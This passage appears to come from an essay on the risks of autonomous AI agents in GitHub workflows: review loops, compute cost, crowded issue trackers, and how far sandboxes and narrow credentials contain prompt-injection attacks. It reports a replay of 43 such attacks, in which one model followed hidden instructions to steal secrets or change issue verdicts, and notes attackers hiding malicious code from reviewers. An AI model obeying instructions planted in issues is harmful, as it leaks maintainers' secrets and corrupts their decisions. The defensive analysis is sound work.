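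That wouldn't catch a scheduled bug finder that independently finds a faulty fix, because its report would restart the count at zero. The project could also require a person's approval when agents have already changed the same file several times in a row.

### Cost and crowded trackers

Computing costs are the easiest to measure. In *Ralph Wiggum Loops* (2026), a developer let three agents work through issues for nine hours. They used 17% of the weekly allowance on the developer's Claude subscription and produced 71 pull requests. Running the tests on these cost more than $12, which a cap on AI spending wouldn't have limited.

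The title refers to a method that restarts the agent from scratch for each task. The essay *agent psychosis* calls this particularly wasteful because the agent can't reuse text that the model has already processed. Many companies would still accept this kind of waste if the work were useful.

A crowded issue tracker is harder to fix, because rejecting bad pull requests doesn't clear it. If users report five bugs a week and a bug finder runs every hour, filing one issue each time, only 5 of the week's 173 new issues come from users, even though the bug finder stays within its limit of one issue per run. Maintainers who skim the list may miss those five, which describe problems that users have run into and that the bug finder may never report.

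Nakibly and Babo counted 18.9 million new public issues and pull requests on GitHub in June 2026 and 29.4 million in September, but these totals don't separate agents' work from people's.

A cap on the number of open agent-filed issues would address crowding better than a cap per run. With a cap of ten, the bug finder could not file an eleventh issue until someone closed one. Maintainers could also hide agent-filed issues from their usual view of the tracker and read them separately.

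GitHub can instead collect a workflow's reports from one day in a single issue, adding the later ones as comments. This shortens the list of issues, but the comments don't count towards the cap. Arming that issue would also give the coding agent every report in it, including any that nobody had checked.

### What sandboxes and narrow credentials contain

People who favor reviewing only the finished change can reply that a good sandbox and narrow credentials prevent the worst of these harms. An agent can't leak a credential it can't reach, and a firewall can stop it from contacting an attacker's server. These measures would deal with many real attacks, since stealing secrets was the most common aim among the 43 Nakibly and Babo found.

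However, the restrictions have to cover more than the agent. Cline had limited its issue agent's GitHub token, and the only secret it gave the agent directly was the key to Anthropic's models. A separate job held the publishing credentials, but the agent's job could still affect the publishing job.

A sandbox gives less protection against an attack that needs only the access the task requires. A triage agent must be able to label issues, so its sandbox will allow a label whether the agent chose it based on the evidence or because a stranger asked for it.

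Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five current models, using simulated tools. Four of the models never followed the hidden instructions. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, followed them in eight attacks. Four of these were among the eight attacks that tried to change an agent's verdict on an issue or pull request, and the other four were among the 19 that tried to steal secrets. A sandbox can't stop attacks on an agent's verdict, and these may also be the most likely to work, though the numbers are small. Luna was the smallest and fastest of the five models, and projects often choose such models for agents that run on every new issue.

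| Harm | Do a sandbox and narrow credentials contain it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks a credential | Mostly, if no job that the agent can affect holds one | Credentials that expire quickly |
| A stranger's text changes how the agent labels an issue | No | A person's decision before any label starts work |
| A hostile instruction passes into an agent-filed issue | No | A trust level that stays with the text |
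| The coding agent adds malicious code | No, but the code stays out of the main branch until someone merges it | Careful review |
| Reports and fixes form a loop | Partly, because the default token doesn't start most workflows | A daily spending limit and a maximum chain length |
| Agents' reports crowd out users' | No | A cap on open agent-filed issues |

GitHub acknowledges that a hijacked agent with no access to secrets could still overwhelm maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests. Caps on these would reduce the number, but an agent could still write something plausible but inappropriate without exceeding them, so GitHub recommends monitoring workflows and reviewing them periodically.

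Reviewing the finished change works better against malicious code than against other harms, because the reviewer sees the code before it merges. An attacker may try to hide malicious code, as the player did with Kings_Herald, so the reviewer should compare the change with the request as GitHub displays it and ask about any code that the visible request doesn't explain.
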